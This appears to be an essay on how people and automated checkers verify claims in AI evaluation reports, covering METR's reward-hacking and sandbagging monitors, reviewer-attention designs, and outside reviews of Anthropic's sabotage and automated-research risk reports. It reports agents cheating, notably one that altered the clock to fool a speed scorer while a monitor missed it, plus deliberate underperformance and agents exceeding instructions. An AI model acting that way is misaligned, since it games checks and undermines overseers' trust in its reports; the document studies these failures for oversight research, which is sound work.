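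METR planted most of the positive cases. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, give up or refuse, and then had another model edit the reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. The dataset includes 1,505 of these runs and 103 natural examples of reward hacking.

METR set the monitors to wrongly flag 5% of the benign runs, which it estimates is about as many false alarms as its staff could handle. At that setting, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

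Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve reward hacking. A monitor with these rates would catch about 17 of them and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980. Its precision would be only 26%, but a person could read 66 transcripts instead of 1,000 and still see most of the reward hacking.

Some of the cheating that monitors missed was surprisingly simple. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead altered the clock so that the scorer would register a thousandth of the actual time. A monitor based on OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with the false explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A keyword search for code that replaces the clock would probably have caught the change.

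Hiding the agent's private reasoning from the monitor made sandbagging harder to detect, but it made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, which tends to leave evidence in the code. METR warns that real sandbagging might look just like the work of a weaker model, in which case neither a person nor a program could detect it from a single transcript. METR's planted examples were often obvious, so the 78% figure may be too optimistic.

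METR doesn't report how many of these cases people would have caught on their own, because people helped to set the labels. Their review matters for accuracy, since METR estimates that about 6% of the 8,229 unreviewed runs it presumed benign have the wrong label. If METR had tested a perfect monitor on those runs, the monitor would have flagged the mislabeled ones, and METR would have counted them all as false alarms. It avoided this by using only the reviewed runs. To measure checkers with error rates of around 5%, a study needs labels with a considerably lower error rate.

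### Testing a judge against a known origin

Researchers can sometimes test a judge without human labels. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, studied how often coding agents exceed their instructions. They took real sessions from a public dataset, cut each one off partway through, and had a model write the next user messages and tool results while the agent under test responded. This method is useful only if the agent can't tell the invented part from a real session.

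To test how realistic the continued sessions were, the researchers showed a model judge one of them beside a genuine transcript and asked which was more realistic. Records show which transcript is genuine, so the judge's answer can be checked. The judge chose the continued sessions 42% of the time. When the researchers used the original, wholly real sessions instead, the judge chose them 43% of the time.

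On its own, the judge's failure to distinguish the continuations could mean either that they were convincing or that the judge could not detect anything. The researchers therefore also tested transcripts that a model had invented from the beginning, and the judge preferred those only 29% of the time. It could evidently recognise some artificial transcripts, which makes its failure on the continuations much more informative. Any study in which a checker finds no problem would benefit from a control like this.

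The result is still weaker than it looks, because the comparison used only ten sessions and each continued transcript began with a stretch of the real one and added at most three invented exchanges. The judge may have scored these transcripts as realistic mainly because so much of each was real. No person took the same test, so the comparison validates the judge but doesn't show whether people would do better.

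Lim and Neo also show how to ask a judge a question whose answer others can check. In one scenario, the agent has to edit a locked file, and one judge decides whether the agent did anything to unlock the file or write to it by another route. A second judge rates from 1 to 10 how far the agent exceeded its instructions. A reader can settle a dispute over the first verdict by finding the command in the transcript, but can't settle whether the agent deserved a 3 or a 5 this way.

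### Results by kind of claim

None of these studies had people and programs look for the same planted faults in AI evaluation reports, and several tested only people or only programs. The table therefore includes the standard used to judge each result.

| Kind of claim | People | Automated checkers | Who or what set the standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A number comes from the stated experiment | Two annotators agreed on 47 of 48; one repeated an earlier verdict on 17 of 20 | Fixed checker: 78 of 85 certificates right, certified share 23%. Model judge: accepted 95% of traceable numbers and 36% of the rest | Two of the paper's authors |
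| A list of a paper's claims is complete | 68.3% found by the average reader | 88.1% found | Adjudicators who could not see the source |
| A claim in a research paper is faulty | 5.6 faults per paper in 96 minutes | 77.2% of the confirmed faults in people's reviews | A list of known faults for people; adjudicated reviews for the program |
| A reviewer's comment is true of the paper | Two annotators agreed at 0.96, where 1 is perfect | At most 38% matched the human labels | The two annotators' consensus |
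| A medical note contains an error worth counting | Clinicians accepted 45 of 46 candidates | 9.3% or 79.0% verified, depending on the instruction | None |
| An agent cheated on a task | Not measured | 87% caught, with 5% of benign runs flagged | Human review |
| An agent underperformed on purpose | Not measured | 78% caught, with 5% of benign runs flagged | Mostly planted cases, which people then reviewed |
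| A transcript records a real session | Not measured | Preferred to a real one: 29% of invented sessions, 42% of continued ones | The known origin of each transcript |

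## Ways to keep reviewers attentive within a team

A reviewer's working conditions affect how many errors she catches. A team can change whether she sees the program's verdict first, what evidence is on her screen, and whether anyone might recheck her work. Some changes should raise coverage by making her less likely to skip claims, while others should raise her detection rate. Researchers have tested several of these changes, though on tasks other than checking evaluation reports.

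| Design | What it should raise | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge before seeing the machine's verdict | Detection rate | Tested on food choices |
| Show source passages instead of a model's explanation | Detection rate | Tested on facts from news articles |
| Show the rules and history behind a request | Detection rate | Tested on agents' requests for approval |
| Plant known errors | Detection rate | Routine at airports, proposed for AI |
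| Rotate reviewers, recheck long runs of approvals | Detection rate | Proposed |
| Recheck some reviews at random | Coverage | Proposed; a related idea tested on road building |

### Judging before the machine

People who see a suggested answer tend to give a similar one, which psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how strongly this affects labelling. In the study, 410 crowdworkers labelled quotes from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy, with five people judging each quote. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

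On the main set of quotes, a majority of unaided workers chose only 40% of GPT-4's labels. Among workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the layout. Disclosing that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster. Workers with written suggestions took about 78 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without, though they also had to rate the suggestions.

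This is a problem if a team then uses the labels to grade the same model, because they are no longer an independent check on it. When GPT-4 was graded against the assisted labels, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although its own labels hadn't changed. The themes were open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have noticed things that the crowdworkers missed, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the suggestions made people's labels worse.

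The same mistake would spoil the correction of a model judge's average. In the earlier example, the judge passed 70% of runs, and 200 human-labelled runs brought the estimate down to 64% ± 4.4 points. If the labellers see the judge's verdicts and fail to correct half of its mistakes, the estimate becomes 67% ± 3.2 points. This estimate is further from the truth, but its interval is narrower because the width depends on how often the labellers disagree with the judge.

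One remedy is to have reviewers record their own verdict before seeing any advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, intended to make people think. Their 199 participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered advice with an explanation, but misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

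| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people with forcing probably also rejected good advice a little more often. That trade-off is reasonable for a reviewer whose job is to catch wrong verdicts.

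The three forcing designs didn't differ detectably, so this isn't evidence that judging first works better than a short wait. If the people who judged first scored near the 27% average, many of them must have abandoned a correct answer when the AI disagreed. A team should therefore store the first verdict and prevent the reviewer from overwriting it. If the reviewer's second verdict differs, a colleague who has seen neither verdict can decide.

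Judging blind takes extra time, and the reviewer may not enjoy it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who did best when the AI was wrong tended to like the system least. A team that chooses review software by reviewers' preferences could easily pick the version that lets the most errors through. On the harder task of finding both the right ingredient and its best replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly benefited from forcing.

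Reporting which method a team used takes almost no effort. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, suggests that buyers of AI systems ask whether reviewers judged the raw outputs independently or saw a model's suggestions first.

### What the reviewer is shown

The form of the evidence affects how many errors people catch, even when they see no suggested verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check an AI's answers to questions such as where a study took place or what it found. The answers were about three articles on threatened animals, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third had only a model's explanation.

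| | Full article | Source passages | Model's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (implied) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (implied) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows follow approximately from the others. If 30% of answers are wrong and people catch a share *D* of them, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2*D* − 1). Solving for *D* gives each group's detection rate. Irons and colleagues confirmed directly that people with explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers.

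Overall accuracy barely shows this, because most answers were right and anyone who accepts almost everything will score well. Suppose a reviewer has one hour and one claim in ten is false. At these speeds and detection rates, she would check 79 claims with the full article and catch about 5.8 false ones. With explanations she would check 142 and catch about 5.7, so the time saved only offsets the lower detection rate. With passages she would check 109 and catch 8.8. These figures are rough, because the times cover only answers that people judged correctly, and detection could fall if errors were rarer than in the experiment.

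The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people because the researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that "a different AI will check the answer". The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong despite its instructions. The result is therefore a good reason to avoid explanations written to justify a verdict, but a model told to look for faults might do less harm, or even help.

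Passages have a different weakness, because the reviewer sees only what the search found. When the answer was a list or a summary, accuracy was lower with passages than with the full article, although this difference could have been due to chance. An evaluation team could show the relevant lines of a transcript first and link each one to the full record.

Reviewers can't see some faults unless they know what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request would find nothing wrong with the recipient or the file name.

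The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, six of them unsafe. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group used a different version of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16 seconds |
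| Also the exact details, such as the file and recipient | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original rule and a log of every step | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which more than doubled the time per decision and led people to approve slightly fewer legitimate requests. The last screen added no facts, but stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked this statement to the entries in the log. It is uncertain whether this helped. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval was 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

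The volunteers also saw far more unsafe requests than a real reviewer would. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead people, though they didn't test one. The safer lesson for evaluation is to put the relevant facts beside the claim. If HAL's page had shown beside the Generalist's score that the grader ran on only 51% of its episodes, a reviewer would have had an obvious reason to investigate.

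### Planted errors

Airport screeners rarely see a bomb, so airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners get a message when they miss a projected image by not responding in time, when they find one, and when they report a threat in a bag that has no projected image and may contain a real weapon.

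*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require threat image projection and that some airports use it to identify screeners who miss too much. This is evidence that people can run such a system every day, but not that it helps screeners find more real weapons. Real weapons are so rare that an airport would struggle to measure any improvement.

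Laboratory work gives better reason to expect an effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, interrupted long searches with short bursts in which targets were common and volunteers got full feedback. The bursts helped volunteers keep performing well afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback stopped.

Feedback may matter as much as the errors themselves. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more of the hidden faults after learning how well they were doing, though practice could explain part of this. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the early errors made little difference, and they apparently came without feedback.

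Planted errors also have to look real, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visual flaws in about one projected image in six. The flaws had a small effect on detection compared with other factors, and the researchers concluded that the method should still work.

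Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting errors in the output of AI agents. If the person overseeing the agent misses one, she might take a break, switch tasks or get more training. Theirs is a position paper and reports no trial. An evaluation team that wanted to try it could proceed as follows:

1. An editor who isn't reviewing the report locks the master version and makes a copy for review.
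2. In the copy, the editor changes a few claims to imitate real faults, such as a doubled cost, a number from the wrong run or a conclusion that goes beyond the test. If other figures depend on a changed number, the editor changes those too, so that a simple inconsistency doesn't give the plant away.
3. The editor leaves the stored results and transcripts alone, so the evidence against each plant remains available, and lists the changes where the reviewer can't see them.
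4. The reviewer, who knows that the copy contains plants, records her verdicts. After each batch, she learns which plants she caught and which she missed.
5. The editor transfers genuine corrections to the master and deletes the copy. This is safer than reversing the planted changes one at a time, because somebody could forget one.
6. Someone reviews the original claims behind the plants, which the reviewer never saw. Before release, a program confirms that the master contains no changes except approved corrections.

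Reading plants takes time away from real claims. If the reviewer spends 20 of her 300 readings on plants, she covers 28% of the real claims instead of 30%. To catch as many real errors as before, she would have to raise her detection rate from 80% to about 86%, which is a lot to expect from someone who is already paying attention. But if her detection rate would otherwise fall to 60%, plants that kept it at 80% would be well worth the time, since she would catch about 22% of all errors instead of 18%.

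Plants also give the team a rough measure of the detection rate, which it would otherwise have to guess. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 plants has an estimated detection rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 94%. That is precise enough to notice that someone has stopped reading, but not to rank colleagues. Whether such data measure performance reliably is a research question even for airports, and *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) addresses it.

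The measurement also applies only to the kinds of error in the sample. An editor can easily plant a wrong total, but would find it much harder to plant a supposed bias test that actually measures reasoning.

### Rotation and long runs of approvals

Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, and moving people between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, to stop the detection rate from falling as people tire or get used to the work. For AI review, these are still proposals. Reviewers of AI-written code do approve more of it as they gain experience, but that could be because the code improved, so it is only a weak argument for rotation.

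The drawback of rotation is that a newcomer doesn't know the benchmark or its usual faults. In the programming experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden faults than beginners did. A team that replaces an experienced reviewer with a fresh one could easily lose more in knowledge than it gains in attention. Rotating reviewers between similar benchmarks would preserve more of that knowledge.

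A team could test whether rotation keeps reviewers attentive by rotating half of its reviewers, chosen at random, and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. Studies of working reviewers are feasible. For example, Buser's thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, includes a four-month field study of screeners that examined time on task and workload.

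A measure that takes less work is to recheck a reviewer's decisions when she approves many claims in a row. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for similar signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who disagrees with the agent less and less. A long run of approvals is more suspicious when there are more errors to find. If 10% of claims are false and the reviewer catches 80% of them, she rejects 8% of claims and has less than a 2% chance of approving the next 50 in a row. If a program has already removed most of the errors and only 1% of claims are false, the same reviewer, just as attentive, would approve 50 in a row about two times out of three.

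An alarm that always goes off after 50 approvals in a row would mostly flag reviewers whose material was good. The team should set the number according to the expected error rate, and have a colleague recheck a sample from the run without knowing the first verdicts. If the colleague finds errors, the team can recheck the whole run.

### Random second checks

The measures so far mainly help people notice faults. A reviewer may also decide to skip a batch of claims because nobody will know. Random second checks give her a reason to read it. If she cares only about her own costs, skipping doesn't pay when:

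*a* × *d* × *F* ≥ *g*

Here *a* is the chance that somebody audits the batch, *d* the chance that the audit detects the skipping, *F* the penalty and *g* the effort she saves by skipping. The left side is her expected penalty.

Suppose skipping saves two hours, an audit detects it 80% of the time, and the penalty is equivalent to 40 hours of work, such as redoing a week's reviews. Then *a* must be at least 2 / (0.8 × 40), or 6.25%, which is one batch in sixteen. If an audit takes as long as the original review, auditing at this rate adds about 6% to the total reviewing time.

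Detecting the skipping is harder than it sounds. Suppose a colleague rereads ten claims that the reviewer approved without opening them. If 10% of claims are false and the colleague catches 80% of false claims, the chance of finding at least one error is 57%. But a diligent reviewer also misses a fifth of the false claims, so the same audit would find at least one of her errors 15% of the time. If the team treats any missed error as proof of skipping, it will punish some honest work, and diligence will protect her less. The condition becomes:

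*a* × (*d* − *f*) × *F* ≥ *g*

The new term *f* is the chance that an audit wrongly blames a diligent reviewer. With these numbers, *a* must be at least 12%, nearly double the earlier figure. A record of which transcripts she opened would be a fairer way to check whether she skipped any, although it can't show that she read them.

Some evidence from other fields suggests that audits deter misconduct. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% for randomly chosen village road projects in Indonesia, and unexplained spending fell by eight percentage points. This supports auditing in general, but not a particular rate such as 6.25%. It also may not apply to reviewers, because skimming a transcript is less deliberate than stealing money.

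A penalty can make a reviewer open every transcript, but it can't make her understand what she reads. If she is tired or inexperienced, the second checks help more by catching her errors than by exposing her to a penalty. They also let the team estimate how many false claims its reviewers certify, as long as the colleague rechecking can't see the first verdict.

### The danger of box-ticking

Critics can object that reviewers will learn to satisfy these measures without paying attention. A reviewer who has to judge first can enter a guess and wait for the program's answer. If the transcript viewer records what she opens, she can open every file without reading any. Mitchell and colleagues accept that monitoring reviewers is subject to Goodhart's law (a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it). They also describe the monitoring as workplace surveillance and warn that employers could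 reuse the data to judge staff performance.

Minutes spent and files opened are weak measures of a reviewer's attention, since people can produce either without checking anything. Agreement between two reviewers is no better, because two people who pass every claim agree perfectly. Tests with planted errors are harder to pass without checking. If a planted error looks like a real claim, the reviewer has to compare it with the evidence to find it, which is what the team wants her to do anyway.

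Planting faults keeps reviewers attentive only to the kinds of faults that the team plants. If every planted fault is a wrong number, reviewers will learn to check the numbers and skim the conclusions. Editors can also plant overstated conclusions, but reviewers may reasonably dispute whether some of them are wrong, so the score will be less clear.

The deterrence formula depends on a penalty, but reviewers who fear being punished for every missed plant will try to avoid difficult claims or flag everything. To address the surveillance problem, a team could reserve penalties for clear cases, such as certifying a transcript that the reviewer never opened, and keep the results for plants out of performance reviews. If reviewers catch only 10 of 20 plants, the team's real claims need another reading before release, and the team can arrange one without knowing who missed which plants.

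## Independent reviewers and binding duties

A team that plants errors to test its reviewers and rechecks their work can still ignore the reviewers' findings. If its managers want to announce a result, they can release the report with the doubts unresolved. Review might be more effective if the reviewer doesn't answer to the people who want the result, or if nobody can release anything until she has finished. Having one safeguard doesn't guarantee the other. A company can publish an outsider's criticism and release the model anyway, or it can require sign-off on every release from a junior employee who is afraid to refuse.

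### A separate team inside the company

The smallest step towards independence is to have another team in the same company criticise the evaluation. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a chain of this kind:

1. Three specialist teams, including one for biology and one for cyber attacks, test the model and summarise their findings in a report.
2. The Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviews and criticises the report.
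3. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive receive both documents and decide which safety standard the model requires.

The stress-testers didn't write the report, so they have less reason to defend it. But they work for the company that wants to release the model, and the description doesn't say that an unanswered criticism would hold up a release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi summed up the last step as the chief executive deciding "whatever he wants". In the next part of the commentary, thezvi called the release correct but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

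Anthropic's later descriptions are shorter. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview outlines the process much as Anthropic later did for Opus 4.8, with internal feedback and then a decision by the Responsible Scaling Officer. This outline doesn't mention the stress-testing team or the chief executive. The equivalent part of the July card for Claude Opus 5 lists Anthropic's sources of evidence but doesn't name any internal reviewer or final decision-maker.

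Anthropic's descriptions of its practice may have changed more than the practice itself. In a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its Stress-Testing Team can read the redacted passages and will comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. But outsiders can hold a company only to the procedure it has published, and Anthropic now publishes less of its procedure.

Anthropic did make one decision wait for a review. Before it let staff use an early version of Mythos Preview widely, it set aside 24 hours for colleagues to check the model's alignment, which it had never done before. A day is enough to find an obvious problem, but hardly enough to read many transcripts. In the same card, Anthropic admits that it discovered oversights late in its evaluation that could have made it underestimate the model's capabilities, and that it isn't confident it has found every such problem.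 This is good evidence that people inside a company can find and disclose their own mistakes, but it is also a reason to want outsiders to check their work.

### An outside scorer

An outside organisation can do the scoring, so the developer never handles the result. The ARC Prize Foundation does this for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it gave the model two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

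The scores differ because ARC Prize ran the model in two harnesses, or scaffolds. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer, and ARC Prize treats the 62.7% as the score to compare with other models. The other uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context during a long task.

Both numbers can be correct, so the certifier had to say which claim each one supports. The 99.9% can reasonably be read to mean that Astra solves nearly all of these puzzles with its maker's software. A claim that Astra is far ahead of its rivals would have to rest on the 62.7%, or on a comparison with rivals' scores using their own software. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which only the higher score supports. ARC Prize added that it was not claiming the model had reached artificial general intelligence. An outside scorer can prevent a developer from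 influencing a score, but it has little control over what the developer then claims the score shows.

### Outside reviews of risk reports

Outside reviewers have to examine the argument for a safety conclusion because there is no single score they can reproduce. METR has been doing this for Anthropic since its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026 it reviewed two more of the company's arguments, both about Opus 4.6.

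Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 concluded that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its stress-testing team's review, and answers to more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found parts of the argument weak, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised the artificial tests of its behaviour and the main evidence about the limits of its abilities was a small staff survey.

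Private access made METR more confident on some points and less confident on others. METR dropped one objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. It also learned that a scan of the training environments had failed on 4% of them, though a basic human check of those found nothing worse than in the rest. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could hide suspicious side tasks. The model had probably done worse at this than reported, which was reassuring about the model but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in other experiments.

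The other argument was that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees, none of whom, according to Anthropic, believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how little that sentence establishes:

- Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, and one of the five never directly answered the question.
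- The lowest answer on offer was a chance of less than 50% within three months. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have counted as a "no", along with someone who put it at 1%.
- The survey's title and opening told staff that it would help to decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. One heading asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR learned about the missing answer from Anthropic, and a less candid company could have concealed it. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not judge for itself whether employees had felt pressured to change their answers, although it had no reason to suspect strong pressure.

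METR agrees that the risk is very low but considers the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it, a distinction that a simple approval would have hidden. METR based its agreement largely on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field of research.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR began this review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. METR could therefore draw on months of public use, which a reviewer deciding before the release would not have had. METR says that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find real weaknesses in a safety argument, but Anthropic's release decision did not depend on it.

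METR also did not deeply investigate whether AI research is a good early warning for dangerous research in other fields, because it lacked the relevant expertise, for example in biological weapons and cybersecurity.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication. It didn't use the veto or remove anything from the review, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. An unused veto can still influence a reviewer who hopes to publish. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if no review appeared.

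METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) goes further, because METR built its own assessment instead of reviewing a developer's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to a repost of its announcement, METR tested internal models and could read their reasoning. The companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an interview about the project, mentions a tester who worked inside Anthropic for three weeks.

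These reviews were all voluntary and can lapse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of Anthropic's board, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) directly tested whether independence makes auditors more truthful. They ran the study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants have to submit a yearly audit of their emissions.

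Under the existing rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator certified auditors and reassessed them every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Despite these rules, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.

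The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

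Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. For one air pollutant, auditors there had reported 7% of readings as over the legal limit, and the colleges found 59%. The results for all pollutants together were:

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
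| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |
| Highest possible precision of "within the limit" | 66% | 92% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Under the old system, if the auditors never wrongly failed a plant, 29 of every 85 readings they passed were actually over the limit. If they did wrongly fail some plants, the number was higher. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

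Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't fully explain the change. These auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, and they started reporting it when doing so would no longer lose them business.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, although the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of the drop is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

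Plants had a reason to care about accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. About one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment. If nobody had been ready to act on bad readings, the auditors might have become more honest without the plants polluting any less.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay mattered, but they did not randomise its timing. They expect the changes to depend on one another. For example, rechecks alone would do little if a lenient auditor could still expect more business from the plants it audited.

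Gujarat's regulator later officially adopted the new arrangement. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*, the January 2015 scheme combined random allocation, a fixed fee and expert rechecks. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment for the reform. The adoption shows that a government considered the system practical, but it doesn't show that the system works as well without researchers running it.

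The result carries over best to evaluation claims that a second person can measure again, such as a score, a cost or the grade on a transcript. A company that picks and pays its own auditor to check such claims tempts the auditor much as a plant did. The result carries over less well to safety conclusions. A second chemist can repeat a reading within days and get a number to compare, but two careful and honest reviewers may disagree about a conclusion such as "no dangerous capability was found", so it would be hard to base anyone's pay on how closely they match.

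The experiment also removed a reason for auditors to lie, which helps only if they can find the truth. Independence would not have helped the engineers who approved SWE-bench Verified's faulty tests, because nobody suggests that they wanted those tests to pass review.

### Courts and journals

Some lawyers have filed documents without checking them for legal cases that a language model had invented, and judges have fined them or ordered them to certify how they used AI. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that lawyers now check AI-written documents because they would be worse off if they didn't.

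Under the earlier break-even rule, if 2% of documents contain an invented case, a $300 check that always finds it is worth paying for only if missing one would cost the lawyer more than $15,000. A court can raise the expected loss from a miss above $15,000 with a fine, a public reprimand or a threat to the lawyer's career.

Cao offers little evidence that this works, mainly a sanction and a standing order from 2023. These show that courts impose duties, but not that invented citations became rarer. Courts have kept finding them since, but many more lawyers now use AI, so an increase in cases wouldn't prove that the penalties failed. To settle the question, someone would have to measure the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations before and after a court introduced penalties.

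Academic reviewers rarely face a penalty for missing an invented source. Cao cites a field report that found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 examined submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper without noticing. If the 300 were typical, compulsory review by several people failed to catch a fault that any of them could have found by looking up the references.

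The contrast with courts is only weak support for penalties, because a lawsuit also has an opposing lawyer who gains by exposing a false citation. Evaluation reports seldom have such an opponent, and a rival company that wanted to challenge a report would rarely have the transcripts.

Some economics journals will not publish an article until they have rerun its authors' code. This gives authors a strong reason to submit working code, since a failure delays their paper. An AI developer could apply the same rule to the numbers in a system card with little effort. The check would confirm only that the code produces the published numbers, so it would not have caught the program that doubled HAL's costs.

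### Duties on AI developers

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. Gujarat's experience is a reason for caution about both measures. It already had compulsory yearly audits and certified auditors, yet at least a third of the readings that those auditors passed were over the limit. A registry can keep out unqualified auditors and record complaints against bad ones, but a registered auditor still has a reason to please the client who chose her.

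Annual audits also happen less often than model releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a yearly audit would cover around six releases, most of them already in use. It could still reveal that a company's checks had become careless, but it would usually come too late to correct a false safety conclusion before anyone relied on it.

An audit's value depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its published safety procedure by looking for the required reports and signatures. For Opus 4.6, such an audit could have confirmed that the survey took place and that the right officials received the results. METR questioned whether the survey supported the conclusion, which takes more expertise and access to judge. If a law requires only the procedural audit, readers could think that someone had also checked the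 conclusion.

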